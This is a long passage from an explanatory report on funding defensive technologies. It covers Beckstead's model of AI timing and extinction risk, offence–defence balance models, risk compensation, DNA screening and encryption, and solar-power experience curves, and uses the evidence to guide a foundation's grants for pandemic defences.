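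GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015), which Nick Beckstead wrote for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, raises a different doubt. Beckstead tried to work out whether speeding up advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. He started with a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median participant put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make the non-AI risks negligible.

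On these assumptions, getting AI a year earlier reduces other risks by 14 ÷ 85, or about 0.165 percentage points, but leaves one year less to prepare. Suppose 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research lost would then add an average of 0.125 points to the risk from AI, so speeding up AI by a year would lower the total risk by about 0.04 points.

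Suppose instead that the risk from AI is 7% and everything else stays the same. Each lost year then adds 0.175 percentage points of risk, and speeding up AI raises the total risk. No survey can reliably distinguish a 5% chance of extinction from a 7% chance, so the model can't establish even whether speeding up AI is good or bad. In a comment on the post, Brian Tomasik put the risk from AI at nearly ten times all the other risks combined. If he is right, speeding it up looks clearly harmful.

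Beckstead listed many other limitations. For example, if AI would arrive in 2050 and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, getting AI a few years earlier wouldn't shorten anyone's exposure to nanotechnology. He concluded that the net effect was unclear. More generally, he described his organisation's ability to predict such things as "highly limited" and said it presumed by default that technological development is good. He still thought the question deserved some effort, in case an especially strong consideration turned up.

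The best reply is that Beckstead chose one of the hardest cases. The direction of his result is so fragile because he subtracted one large, uncertain number from another of about the same size. The foundation's masks have a plausible benefit and no comparable harm to subtract, so even a large error in estimating the benefit wouldn't change the direction of the result. The default presumption doesn't help the foundation choose, because the vaccine, the masks and the sensor all count as technological development.

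### Three cases

A funder can make this judgement easier to check by writing down the risk, the technology's direct effect, the second-order effects (mainly how people will respond), and finally how likely the technology is to lower that risk. Three technologies that Sandberg discusses illustrate this, though the probabilities given here are rough judgements.

Post-quantum encryption is meant to stop people from using quantum computers to read other people's secrets. Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to crack nearly all current encryption. The main threat is to public-key systems, which let strangers set up a secure connection and rely on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring very large numbers. Post-quantum systems rely on other problems, for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. They therefore reduce the risk directly,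 by preventing an attacker with a quantum computer from decrypting the message.

Adopting these encryption systems helps even before a quantum computer can break the old ones, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them later. The main second-order worry is that the newer systems have had less scrutiny and may have flaws that an ordinary computer can exploit. Organisations can reduce this danger by using old and new encryption together, so that an attacker has to break both. Better encryption also does little to help anyone build a quantum computer. It seems reasonable to be about 95% confident that adopting these systems reduces risk.

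**DNA synthesis screening** is meant to stop people from ordering the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen from a company that makes DNA. The company's software compares each order with a list of known threats, and staff can investigate or refuse any order that matches. Sandberg thinks screening needs to go beyond such lists, and that benchtop machines, which make DNA in the user's laboratory, will also need new safeguards.

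Attackers might get around DNA synthesis screening by using a company that doesn't screen or a benchtop synthesiser, which would make screening less useful but not harmful. A more serious possibility is that attackers could learn what to look for from a detailed list of dangerous sequences, so its makers have to control who sees it. Screening might also make governments complacent about other defences. Overall, screening seems about 90% likely to reduce risk, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

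**Strong encryption for everyone.** The answer depends on which risk the funder names. If the risk is that thieves or spies will read private messages, the direct effect is clearly protective, and 95% confidence is again reasonable. If the risk is that a small group will plan a mass-casualty attack, encryption hides the group's messages from the police but also protects hospitals, laboratories and power stations from people who would steal their secrets, so confidence much above 50% is hard to justify either way.

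In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption over concerns about crime and national security. Sandberg reports that its export controls largely failed because people could easily copy the code and internet trade was growing. Releasing a technology that spreads this easily is almost irreversible. Even with better forecasts, people would still have to judge how to weigh privacy and security when adding up encryption's effects.

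### What to do when the direction is unclear

When two projects look about equally valuable, the one with the more direct effect is usually the better choice. Suppose each step between a project and its benefit has an 80% chance of working. A project with two steps then has a 64% chance of delivering the benefit, and one with five has a 33% chance. At each extra step, someone may also respond in a way the funder didn't expect.

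A funder can also pay in stages, and the option to stop can be worth more than a better initial guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 60% chance of removing 10 units of risk and a 40% chance of adding 12. Funding it all at once removes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2 units, on average. If a pilot shows whether the project would add or remove risk before it does any harm, and the funder stops the bad version, the average rises to 6 units. Even if the pilot catches only half of the bad cases, the average is 3.6 units.

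The OECD similarly recommends that regulators consider measures between a ban and full approval, such as allowing a technology but periodically reviewing its effects, since somebody in the early 1800s could not have predicted what new technologies would lead to. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge himself proposed several similar remedies, including keeping other options open and choosing technologies that still perform well when people have made mistakes. He also preferred many small units to a few large, specialised ones, because small units leave more choices for later. For the foundation, this is a reason to keep a second mask supplier even if the first is slightly cheaper.

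Stopping a project only helps if it happens before an irreversible step. Soviet censors could have kept Ufimtsev's work secret before it was published, but not afterwards. A vaccine grant should therefore have a review before researchers publish a method that could also help an attacker, and a sensor grant should have one before a government installs the network. Before making the first payment, the foundation should write down what would make it stop, because later its staff will have their jobs and the foundation's reputation to protect. Reviewers who gain nothing if the project continues should decide whether to stop it.

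Each review also delays the defence. A three-month delay is often worth accepting if the danger is a lasting one and the project could backfire. If a step risk may come soon, the foundation should prefer projects whose direct effect is clear enough that it can fund them without a long pilot.

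## What does it mean for a technology to favour defence, and when does defence backfire?

A technology favours defence when it makes an attack cost more relative to the cost of stopping it. Political scientists developed this idea largely to compare eras of military technology, and people who want to speed up protective technologies now apply it to whole fields. The blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, for example, summarises a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND as concluding that biology is "tilted toward the attacker". That conclusion is little help to a funder, because the balance depends on the attacker and their aim. A defence can also improve the balance in one conflict while making another more dangerous.

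### A cost ratio for one kind of attack

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis suggested two ways to compare the ease of attack and defence: what each side gets for its money, and how much a side gains by striking first. Most later writers have used only the first, according to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). For example, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the *offence–defence balance* as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs a $3 million force to overcome a $1 million defence, the balance is 3:1.

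A ratio above 1:1 favours the defender, but people also use these terms in a relative sense. Van Evera thinks that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls offence dominant when conquest is easier than usual. The relative sense is more useful to a funder, because a defence that moves the balance from 1:10 to 1:5 is an improvement even though the attacker still has the advantage.

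Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offence-defence balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. For example, a country that can easily defend half its territory may be unable to defend all of it. Similarly, masks seriously hinder someone who wants to start a pandemic with an airborne virus, but they don't hinder someone who wants to poison a politician's drink.

Jervis cared about the balance because of the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If attacking is easy, states have more reason to fear one another and to strike first. Other scholars dispute the implication that any shift towards defence should make war less likely. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence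 has a large advantage, and worst when offence has an intermediate one, because they then need expensive forces to deter each other. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper.

If this is right, a technology that moves the balance only part of the way towards defence could leave two rival states worse off. The result matters less for pandemics, because it depends on wars being less destructive when attack is easy, and an engineered virus would not kill fewer people just because it was easy to make.

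### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that a single spending ratio can be misleading, because the outcome can also depend on how much each side spends. A side that wins with $3 million against $1 million won't necessarily win with $6 million against $2 million. Suppose a defender can afford a wall along only half its border, so the attacker goes round it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the attacker has a much harder problem. France's Maginot Line, which didn't cover the Belgian border, is a real example, and cost was apparently a significant reason for the gap.

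Their clearest model is about software. A program contains N flaws, and an attacker and a defender both search for them. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the two sides' discoveries are independent, and nobody adds new flaws. The attacker only benefits from flaws that the defender hasn't found, known as zero-days. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, with neither above N, the attacker can expect to have

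A × (N − D)/N

zero-days. The table gives the results for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. As the defender approaches a complete search, the attacker has fewer flaws left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

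The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's also changes. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender who puts in 1, but only 2 units against a defender who puts in 5. The ratio falls from 1.1:1 to 0.4:1 although the technology is the same. Against a defender who puts in 9, the attacker needs 10 units, and beyond that no amount of effort is enough.

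Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of an invasion. With the values they use for illustration, an attacker can strike at any of ten points, needs more than twice the defender's force to break through at a point, and can fit at most one unit of force there. If both armies have 2 units, the defender has to spread its army across all ten points, with 0.2 units at each. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If both armies have 5 units, the defender has 0.5 units at each point. The attacker would then need more than one unit at a point to break through, so the limit of one unit per point keeps it out.

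The Normandy landings illustrate both ends of this pattern. The Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its forces across many possible landing sites. Germany could have defended all the plausible sites more easily if both sides had had far more troops, while the Allies might not have landed a large enough force to achieve their aims if both sides had had far fewer.

This pattern appears when a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, and an attack stopped at every point fails overall. Until every point is covered, there must also be gaps that the attacker can exploit. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, and every missile that gets past strikes the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on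 the ship on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. The ship can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but think drones might eventually be able to fill the sky this way, since they can hover and coordinate.

They leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest a way to compare defences against such attacks. A vaccine against one virus closes one gap, but an attacker can choose a different virus. A good mask filters particles whatever virus they carry, so it comes much closer to covering every point. This favours broad defences over narrow ones, provided people use them.

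Under this model, funders also have reason to care about who gets a new tool. Suppose each side puts 2 units of effort into looking for flaws. A tool that doubles everyone's effort raises the expected number of zero-days from 1.6 to 2.4. If only defenders get the tool, the number falls to 1.2. If both sides had started at 5 units, giving everyone the tool would have eliminated zero-days. So differential access is most valuable while defenders are still far from a complete search.

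It is hard to know where real software lies on this curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss Eric Rescorla's claim that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, which would put both sides near the low end. They thought the best evidence supported him but did not settle the matter, and that evidence predates today's AI tools. Lahav, in *The End-State Fallacy* (2026), argues that AI is currently scaling attacks faster than defences, whatever the long-run balance. He heads a security company and so has an interest in that conclusion. But it is compatible with the model, in which the long run can favour defenders after a dangerous middle period.

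If automated tools lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, defenders benefit, because fewer of the flaws attackers find are zero-days. But developers keep introducing new flaws, and users who don't install updates remain exposed to flaws that defenders found long ago.

### A wall that helps a third country attack

The 2026 essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, from The Course Correct, criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that people can make the world safe mainly by inventing defensive technologies. Its central example involves three invented countries called Countryland, Nationplace and Stateground.

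If Countryland attacks Nationplace, it has to spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on defence, so the balance is 3:1. If Nationplace attacks Countryland, it spends only a sixth of what Countryland needs for defence, so the balance is 1:6. Multiplying the two gives a *compound balance* of

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2,

which the essay takes to mean that both countries have reason to attack. Countryland then builds a wall, which changes the second balance from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance rises to 3:1, and both countries now have reason to defend.

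But Stateground has a secret stock of highly contagious biological weapons, which it has never used on Countryland because the disease might spread back to its own people. The wall removes that danger, so the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes, say, 1:50. The essay averages the two conflicts by taking the square root of 3 × 1/50, which gives about 1:4. The system as a whole now favours attack, even though the wall worked against one enemy.

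The essay is right that a country can face a different balance in each conflict, and that improving one can worsen another. Both points follow from the definition. The multiplication is also correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws. The compound balance is

(Countryland's attack ÷ Nationplace's defence) × (Nationplace's attack ÷ Countryland's defence).

Swapping the two denominators doesn't change the product, so it also equals

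(Countryland's attack ÷ Countryland's defence) × (Nationplace's attack ÷ Nationplace's defence).

If the product is a half, at least one of these fractions is below 1, so attack is cheaper than defence for at least one country, though not necessarily both. Suppose attack costs Nationplace 1 and defence costs it 3. The original ratios then imply that attack costs Countryland 9 and defence 6, so defence is cheaper for Countryland. Even a cheap attack may not be worth making, since these ratios leave out what each side would win or lose in a war.

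The danger from Stateground depends on an invented case in which a wall stops a contagious disease as well as an army. Even by the essay's account, the problem may disappear if enough people still cross the border. The 1:50 figure is only an example. The mechanism is still plausible, because an aggressor can protect itself in the same way by vaccinating its own side.

The averaging rule is the weakest step. The essay calculates the average after the wall but not before it, because it never gives Stateground's earlier balance. The wall improves the first balance sixfold, from 1:2 to 3:1, so the average gets worse only if the second balance deteriorates by more than that. If Stateground's balance was 1:10 before the wall, the average improves slightly, from about 1:4.5 to about 1:4. The wall would then count as an improvement under the rule, even though it made a biological attack five times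 cheaper relative to defence. The average also omits the conflict between Nationplace and Stateground. Including that conflict at 1:1 would change the final figure from about 1:4 to about 1:2.6 without making anyone safer.

The essay calls the right rule an open question and mentions weighting conflicts by the harm they would do, which is a better approach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the wall cuts the chance of an invasion that kills 1 million people from 10% to 2%, but raises the chance of a biological attack that kills 20 million from 0.1% to 1%. Expected deaths rise from 120,000 to 220,000, so the wall is a mistake. If it raises the chance of a biological attack only to 0.3%, expected deaths fall to 80,000 and the wall is worth building. The decision therefore depends on how Stateground would respond, which can't be worked out from a ratio of costs.

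The essay is less critical of the foundation's masks than its title suggests. It accepts that in some conflicts, such as bioterrorism by a lone attacker, one side can sensibly be seen as always the defender. It also describes some work on defensive technology, especially in biology, as very promising if done carefully.

### A defence can threaten a rival's deterrent

A missile shield can tempt its owner to strike first. Suppose two rivals have 200 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 80% of incoming warheads. If its rival fires everything, 40 warheads get through, which is still a catastrophe. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90% of its rival's warheads on the ground, the rival has 20 left to fire back, and 4 get through.

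The rival can't be sure that the owner won't do this. It may plan to launch its warheads sooner in a crisis, before it loses them, or it may build more. To land 20 warheads after a first strike, as it could before the shield existed, it would need 1,000 instead of 200. A full attack by the rival would then put 200 warheads through the shield, as many as when there was no shield. The owner would have paid for a shield without becoming any safer from a full attack, and there would be 800 more warheads in the world.

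According to an essay from the Oxford Emerging Threats Group Journal, the United States and the Soviet Union responded to missile defences in roughly this way during the Cold War. They developed missiles with several warheads, as well as decoys and manoeuvrable warheads.

This objection applies only when an opponent relies on being able to retaliate and can restore that ability. That is true of states with nuclear weapons, but not of lone attackers or of laboratory accidents, which involve no opponent. Vaccine stockpiles also don't weaken any state's nuclear deterrent. A secret stockpile reserved for soldiers might still worry other governments, because a country preparing to use a biological weapon might build one too. A foundation that pays for vaccines can reduce this worry by funding public stockpiles that several countries share.

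### People may take more risks

Protection can lead people to take more risks, a response called *risk compensation*. A government with good bunkers may be more willing to start a war, and a laboratory with a good vaccine may try more dangerous experiments.

How much extra risk would cancel the benefit? Suppose a defence removes a fraction e of the expected harm from each risky act, and people respond by increasing the number of such acts by a fraction r. Total harm is then multiplied by

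(1 − e) × (1 + r),

so it rises only if r is greater than e/(1 − e). A defence that removes 40% of the harm still helps unless people take at least 67% more risks. One that removes 90% helps unless they take risks ten times as often. Risk compensation is therefore much more likely to cancel a weak defence than a strong one.

A defence is more likely to backfire when only the people taking the risk have it. If a laboratory vaccinates only its own staff and then expands its dangerous work, people outside get little of the protection, so even a small increase in risk could leave them worse off. A funder can avoid much of this problem by protecting the public as well, or by making the money conditional on the laboratory not expanding that work.

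Risk compensation is most worrying with rival states, whose leaders may deliberately act more boldly behind a defence. Owning masks doesn't make a natural outbreak more likely, and someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has no reason to be encouraged when people are better protected. Laboratory accidents fall in between, because they are unintended but people still choose which experiments to run and how carefully to run them.

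### The attack may move elsewhere

An attacker who faces a strong defence may switch to another weapon or another victim. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* illustrates the general logic of substitution with oil. If the price of a barrel rises from $100 to $200, a plastics manufacturer that can use vegetable oil for $150 will switch. Its costs rise by $50 instead of $100, because buyers never have to pay more than the price of their best substitute.

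Attackers' ability to switch weapons also limits what a defence can achieve. Suppose an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible expects to kill 1,000 with one weapon or 800 with another. If a defence cuts the first weapon's expected toll by 40%, to 600, the attacker switches to the second, and the defence saves 200 lives rather than 400. In the formula for the value of an earlier defence, the fraction e should therefore be 20%, not 40%.

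In this example, switching only shrinks the benefit. But it can make the defence do more harm than good if the attacker had some other reason to prefer the less harmful option. An army might have chosen a limited attack because it was cheap, then turn to a much more destructive one once the limited attack stops working. The Course Correct gives a similar example, in which Countryland might decide to conquer all of Nationplace if a slightly better defence makes taking half of it less attractive. The Oxford Emerging Threats Group Journal essay warns that defences against one specific weapon can encourage rivals to develop a wider range of weapons, and suggests that this makes relying on defence harmful overall for some classes of technology.

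States have the money, staff and time to develop those alternatives. A lone attacker usually has fewer options, and an accident involves no attacker who could switch. Organised groups may also be able to switch. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in 1993 and carried out a chemical attack in 1995. This shows that a terrorist group can pursue more than one kind of weapon, though it isn't evidence that defences push attackers from one to another. For a foundation worried about pandemics, a switch from biological to chemical weapons would still be a large gain, because a chemical weapon can't spread from person to person around the world.

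### Does a good defence deter attackers?

A defence might also discourage an attack by convincing the attacker that it will probably fail, which is called *deterrence by denial*. Deterrence by punishment relies instead on the threat of retaliation. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes renewed interest in the Pentagon in adapting deterrence to biological threats. Many people expect an attacker to use biological weapons secretly, so timely detection and attribution matter a great deal. According to the report, the necessary technologies are largely available, but nobody has yet combined them into a layered defence.

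Denial depends on what the attacker believes. *Beyond Deterrence*, an article on strategies of denial, describes how a loss of tactical performance can make an adversary uncertain, afraid and more pessimistic about its chances. A defence won't have these effects on an attacker who has never heard of it or doesn't think it works. The standard cautionary example is the First World War. Machine guns and barbed wire had made conquest in Europe much harder, but many leaders still expected new technology to make war quick and decisive.

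The Oxford Emerging Threats Group Journal essay argues that it is hard to convince attackers that a defence works. Spending a lot of money proves only that a government is serious. The essay cites BioWatch, a programme the United States ran for many years to detect biological attacks, as a costly system whose underlying technology was poor. Publishing test results would be more convincing, but it might also show attackers how to get round the defence.

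This dilemma is less severe for some defences than for others. A manufacturer can publish exactly how well a mask filters particles, because knowing the figure doesn't help an attacker make particles that pass through it. Publishing the details of a sensor network is riskier, because an attacker could use a list of its locations and the pathogens it recognises to work out what it misses. All else being equal, a funder should prefer defences that still work when the attacker knows everything about them.

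It matters most that a defence is seen and believed when the potential attacker is a rival state. Rival states have intelligence services that can study a defence, so they are the easiest attackers to deter with a good defence and the most able to exploit its weaknesses. A lone attacker may never look at the evidence that a defence works, and accidents can't be deterred. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, whom investigators suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. He worked in the US Army's biodefence laboratory and would have known a good deal about its defences.

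None of this reduces the protection a defence gives once an attack has begun. Suppose a defence removes 40% of the harm from an attack. Expected harm falls by 40% even if the defence deters nobody. If it also halves the chance of an attack, expected harm falls by 70%. A funder should base the decision on the 40% figure, and rely on the further reduction from deterrence only if there is good evidence that the likely attacker is paying attention to the defence.

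### Four things to check

Before funding a defence, the foundation should write down its answers to these questions:

- **Which attacker is it for?** If the answer is a rival state, check whether the defence weakens that state's ability to retaliate. If it is a lone attacker or an accident, don't count on deterrence.
- **What is the attacker trying to do?** A defence against a pandemic may do nothing against an assassination, and one that protects most people may still fail if the attacker needs only a single gap.
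- **What will the attacker do next?** Name the best remaining option, estimate the harm it would do, and subtract that from the benefit. Include the possibility that the attacker gets the same technology.
- **Who else is affected?** Look for people who might take more risks, neighbours who might become easier targets, and governments that might mistake the defence for preparation to attack.

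## Which technologies can deliberate effort bring into use sooner?

Money brings a technology into use sooner when it removes an obstacle that nobody else is about to remove. A defence that is effective, safe and hard to evade can therefore still be a poor choice for a grant.

### Estimating the years brought forward

The number of years a grant brings a technology forward is the gap between when people start using it and when they would have started without the grant. A funder can observe only the first date, and has to estimate the second by guessing who else would have paid for the technology and when.

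Suppose an antiviral drug would be ready four years after a grant. Without the grant, there is a 50% chance that another funder starts the same work a year later and a 30% chance that one starts five years later. There is a 20% chance that nobody starts it within the 20 years the foundation cares about, in which case the grant gains 16 years of use. The average gain is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 16 = 5.2 years.

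More than half of the average gain comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would act, so that is the estimate to investigate. The foundation can ask companies what they plan to develop, and find out what other funders have turned down and why. If the drug has only a 50% chance of working, the average gain falls to 2.6 years.

It also helps to write down what is holding the technology back. The obstacle may be science (nobody knows how to make it work), engineering (it works in a laboratory but not in a factory), or a lack of money, regulatory approval or buyers. Funding the obvious project may not remove the obstacle. Sandberg gives the example of Emanuel Swedenborg, who observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. A patron who paid for better wings in 1715 would have gained nothing, because the motor was missing. Much better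 targets are what Sandberg calls "sleeping beauties", technologies such as long-distance signalling by semaphore that people knew about for a long time before anyone made the necessary effort.

Even when an obstacle is real, working on a different one may bring the technology into use sooner. Suppose a vaccine needs three years of research, two years of trials and then four years to build a factory, for a total of nine years. Halving the research time saves a year and a half, while building the factory during the research and trials saves four years. But the funder may then have paid for a factory to make a vaccine that fails.

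The standard examples of deliberately speeding up a technology are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Sandberg thinks each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more. But he considers them bad examples because both grew out of arms races and used a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. A foundation has neither an arms race to drive its work nor that much money.

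### Where the market will pay

Deliberate effort usually does little to speed up a technology that already has a strong commercial market. Moulange mentions in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. A grant to continue work on the tuberculosis vaccine might have brought it into use years sooner, whereas a grant for the shingles vaccine would probably have sped it up very little.

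Markets do especially badly at protecting people against rare disasters. Suppose a firm could keep a spare mask factory ready for $10 million a year, and a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year. In a pandemic, the factory would earn an extra $200 million in profit and prevent harm worth $5 billion. The firm can expect to earn an average of $4 million a year from the factory, less than half the cost, so it doesn't keep one ready, even though the expected benefit to everyone is $100 million a year, ten times the cost.

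The firm can't collect most of that benefit, because masks also protect people whom the wearers would otherwise have infected, and those people pay nothing. Governments may also cap prices in an emergency. And with a 2% chance each year, the firm might wait 50 years for its first good year, which few shareholders would tolerate.

General health spending doesn't fill the gap. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz asks how the United States could spend about $200 billion a year on biomedical research and still be so badly prepared for Covid-19, when such a disease was widely expected.

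A technology may lack a market because nobody wants it. Moulange argues that businesses are more likely than academics to finish a useful product, because customers only pay once it is useful to them. A foundation that avoids every technology with paying customers will appear to bring technologies into use the most years sooner, but many of the things it funds will be unwanted. The best candidates face an obstacle that no company has reason to remove, and have somebody ready to buy or use the result once that obstacle is gone.

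### Solar power and the experience curve

Solar power is the best-documented case of people speeding up a protective technology, in this case a substitute for fossil fuels. As Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* explains, the price has dropped by about a fifth each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. This pattern is an *experience curve*. If P₀ is the price when the cumulative volume is V₀, the price at volume V is

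P = P₀ × (V/V₀)^(−0.32),

since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. Halving the price takes about three doublings, or nearly nine times the volume. If volume doubles every two years, the price falls by about 11% a year.

Under this formula, an order of a given size lowers the price far more early on. If manufacturers have made 1 million units of a new sensor, an order for another million doubles the total and should cut the price by 20%. If they have made a billion, the same order cuts the price by about 0.03%.

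All of this assumes that higher volume causes prices to fall. Our World in Data contrasts solar power with Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip as a function of time. If solar panels had been getting cheaper just because time passed, buying more of them would not have sped up the fall. When volume grows at a steady rate, price falls smoothly plotted against either volume or time, so the curve alone can't show whether volume is the cause. Sandberg adds that experience curves may partly reflect survivorship bias, since people are more likely to study technologies that succeeded.

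### How much did public support do?

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to get round this problem by modelling a solar panel's cost from features such as its efficiency, the silicon it uses and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each change had contributed to the fall in cost from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They attributed 59% of this fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning through routine production.

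From these figures they estimated that policies that stimulated the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for about 60% of the fall. The estimate attributes all the economies of scale and learning to those policies, along with half of the research. This rests on the rough assumption that private firms did half of the research and were as productive at it as the public sector. If private research had no effect, which Kavlak and colleagues think unlikely, the share drops to roughly a third. Crediting policy with all the growth in factories is generous, because some firms would have expanded anyway.

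The causes also changed over time. Larger factories contributed 8% of the fall up to 2001 and 36% of it afterwards. As much as 23% of the total came from outside the solar industry, partly because makers of computer chips had learned to produce and slice silicon. A funder who looked only at solar projects would have missed this outside contribution.

In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) estimated how subsidies for people who install solar panels affected the amount installed. He fitted a model of competing manufacturers to data from 2010 to 2015. Without the subsidies, installation would have been 51% lower if manufacturers had behaved the same way, and 78% lower after accounting for their weaker incentive to innovate. German subsidies led firms everywhere to improve their panels, and 86% of the extra installation from this innovation took place outside Germany.

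Gerarden's estimate can be roughly converted into years of delay. If the total capacity ever shipped had also been 78% lower, the experience curve implies that panels would have cost about 60% more. With total capacity doubling every two years, the industry would have been a little over four years behind. This overstates the shortfall, because many panels were already in use before 2010, but it leaves out the further delay from higher prices reducing later sales. It also assumes that the experience curve is correct.

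The best evidence on Chinese policy comes from *Ray of Hope?*, in which Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) compared cities that introduced solar subsidies with similar cities that did not. Patenting rose by 64%, according to their summary of the results. In their wider model, which allows for firms taking business from one another, the subsidies account for 40–50% of the changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues between 2004 and 2020. Innovation subsidies gave more benefit for the money than production or installation subsidies.

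These shares can't be added together to get the total effect of public policy. According to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, Chinese firms exported the vast majority of their panels until 2012, so German households were using German subsidies to buy panels that Chinese subsidies had helped to make. Some of the gain may also have come at others' expense. In a preliminary paper, Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) found that competition from subsidised Chinese firms reduced solar innovation in the rest of the world.

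The evidence is still good enough to conclude that public money brought cheap solar power forward, probably by years. It is weaker evidence about the foundation's choices, because solar had decades of support from several governments and people buy electricity every day. Like solar panels, masks and sensors can be mass-produced, so early orders might make them cheaper. Nobody can practise mass-producing a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, but manufacturers can get better at making vaccines of the same type.

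### When early money helps

Technologies also differ in how quickly they respond to spending. Sandberg describes two common patterns. Some technologies follow an S-shaped curve, where heavy investment brings little progress at first, then rapid growth, then a plateau. Others make their largest gains at the start, as research in a new area often does. The table uses invented figures to show what share of its full potential each kind of project reaches.

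| Total spending | S-shaped project | Early-gain project |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3% | 40% |
| $20 million | 10% | 60% |
| $30 million | 50% | 70% |
| $40 million | 90% | 76% |

A foundation with $40 million and two equally valuable S-shaped projects should fund only one, because the full amount would take one project to 90%, while splitting it would take both to 10%. If both are early-gain projects, it should split the money, because 60% of both is worth more than 76% of one. A small grant to an S-shaped project can still be worthwhile if others have already provided the first $20 million or agreed to provide the rest.

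So the foundation should fund work that yields its largest gains early while that work is still neglected, and move on as returns fall. A technology whose progress follows an S-curve needs funders who are willing to wait for it to take off. After that, private investors can see the growth too, so a grant adds less.

A technology on the flat early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like a dead end. This makes it hard to fund projects in stages, because reviewers who require better performance every year will cancel the ones that need patience. Reviewers can instead check whether the team has removed a specific obstacle. For a sensor, that might mean developing a chemical coating that survives a month in the air, even if the sensor as a whole still detects almost nothing.

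### When is a problem ready for a technological fix?

Sandberg's conditions for a technological fix come from three rules that Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed in *Nature* in 2008 for judging whether research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology largely embodies the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
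2. People can judge its effects by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination has been a success. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. Because the benefit is clear, doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate without agreeing on much else. Researchers have also had more than two centuries to improve a core technique that began with folk wisdom and trial and error rather than basic science.

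Sarewitz and Nelson use the teaching of reading as their example of failure. No device can give a child the skill directly, so the result depends on teachers, training, incentives and how schools are organised. No method has stayed dominant, and they found no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Research also has no standard core to build on. They conclude that research programmes on such problems shouldn't promise success in the short or medium term.

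Masks meet these rules less well than laboratory filtration tests suggest. Sarewitz points out in Issues in Science and Technology that a mask's benefit in daily life also depends on its material, how and where people wear it, and how close they stand to others. He thinks a century of better instruments has not reduced this uncertainty much. He was writing largely about cloth masks, and a well-fitted respirator does better on the first rule because less depends on the wearer's surroundings. But the foundation should not treat a filtration figure as the fraction of infections prevented.

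The rules are most useful as a first screen within a wider process of choosing technologies, which is how Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) interpret them. The rules identify where research is likely to produce useful results soon. A project that fails them may still be worth funding if the danger is distant, or if the money is for training and organisation instead of research.

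### The unilateralist's curse

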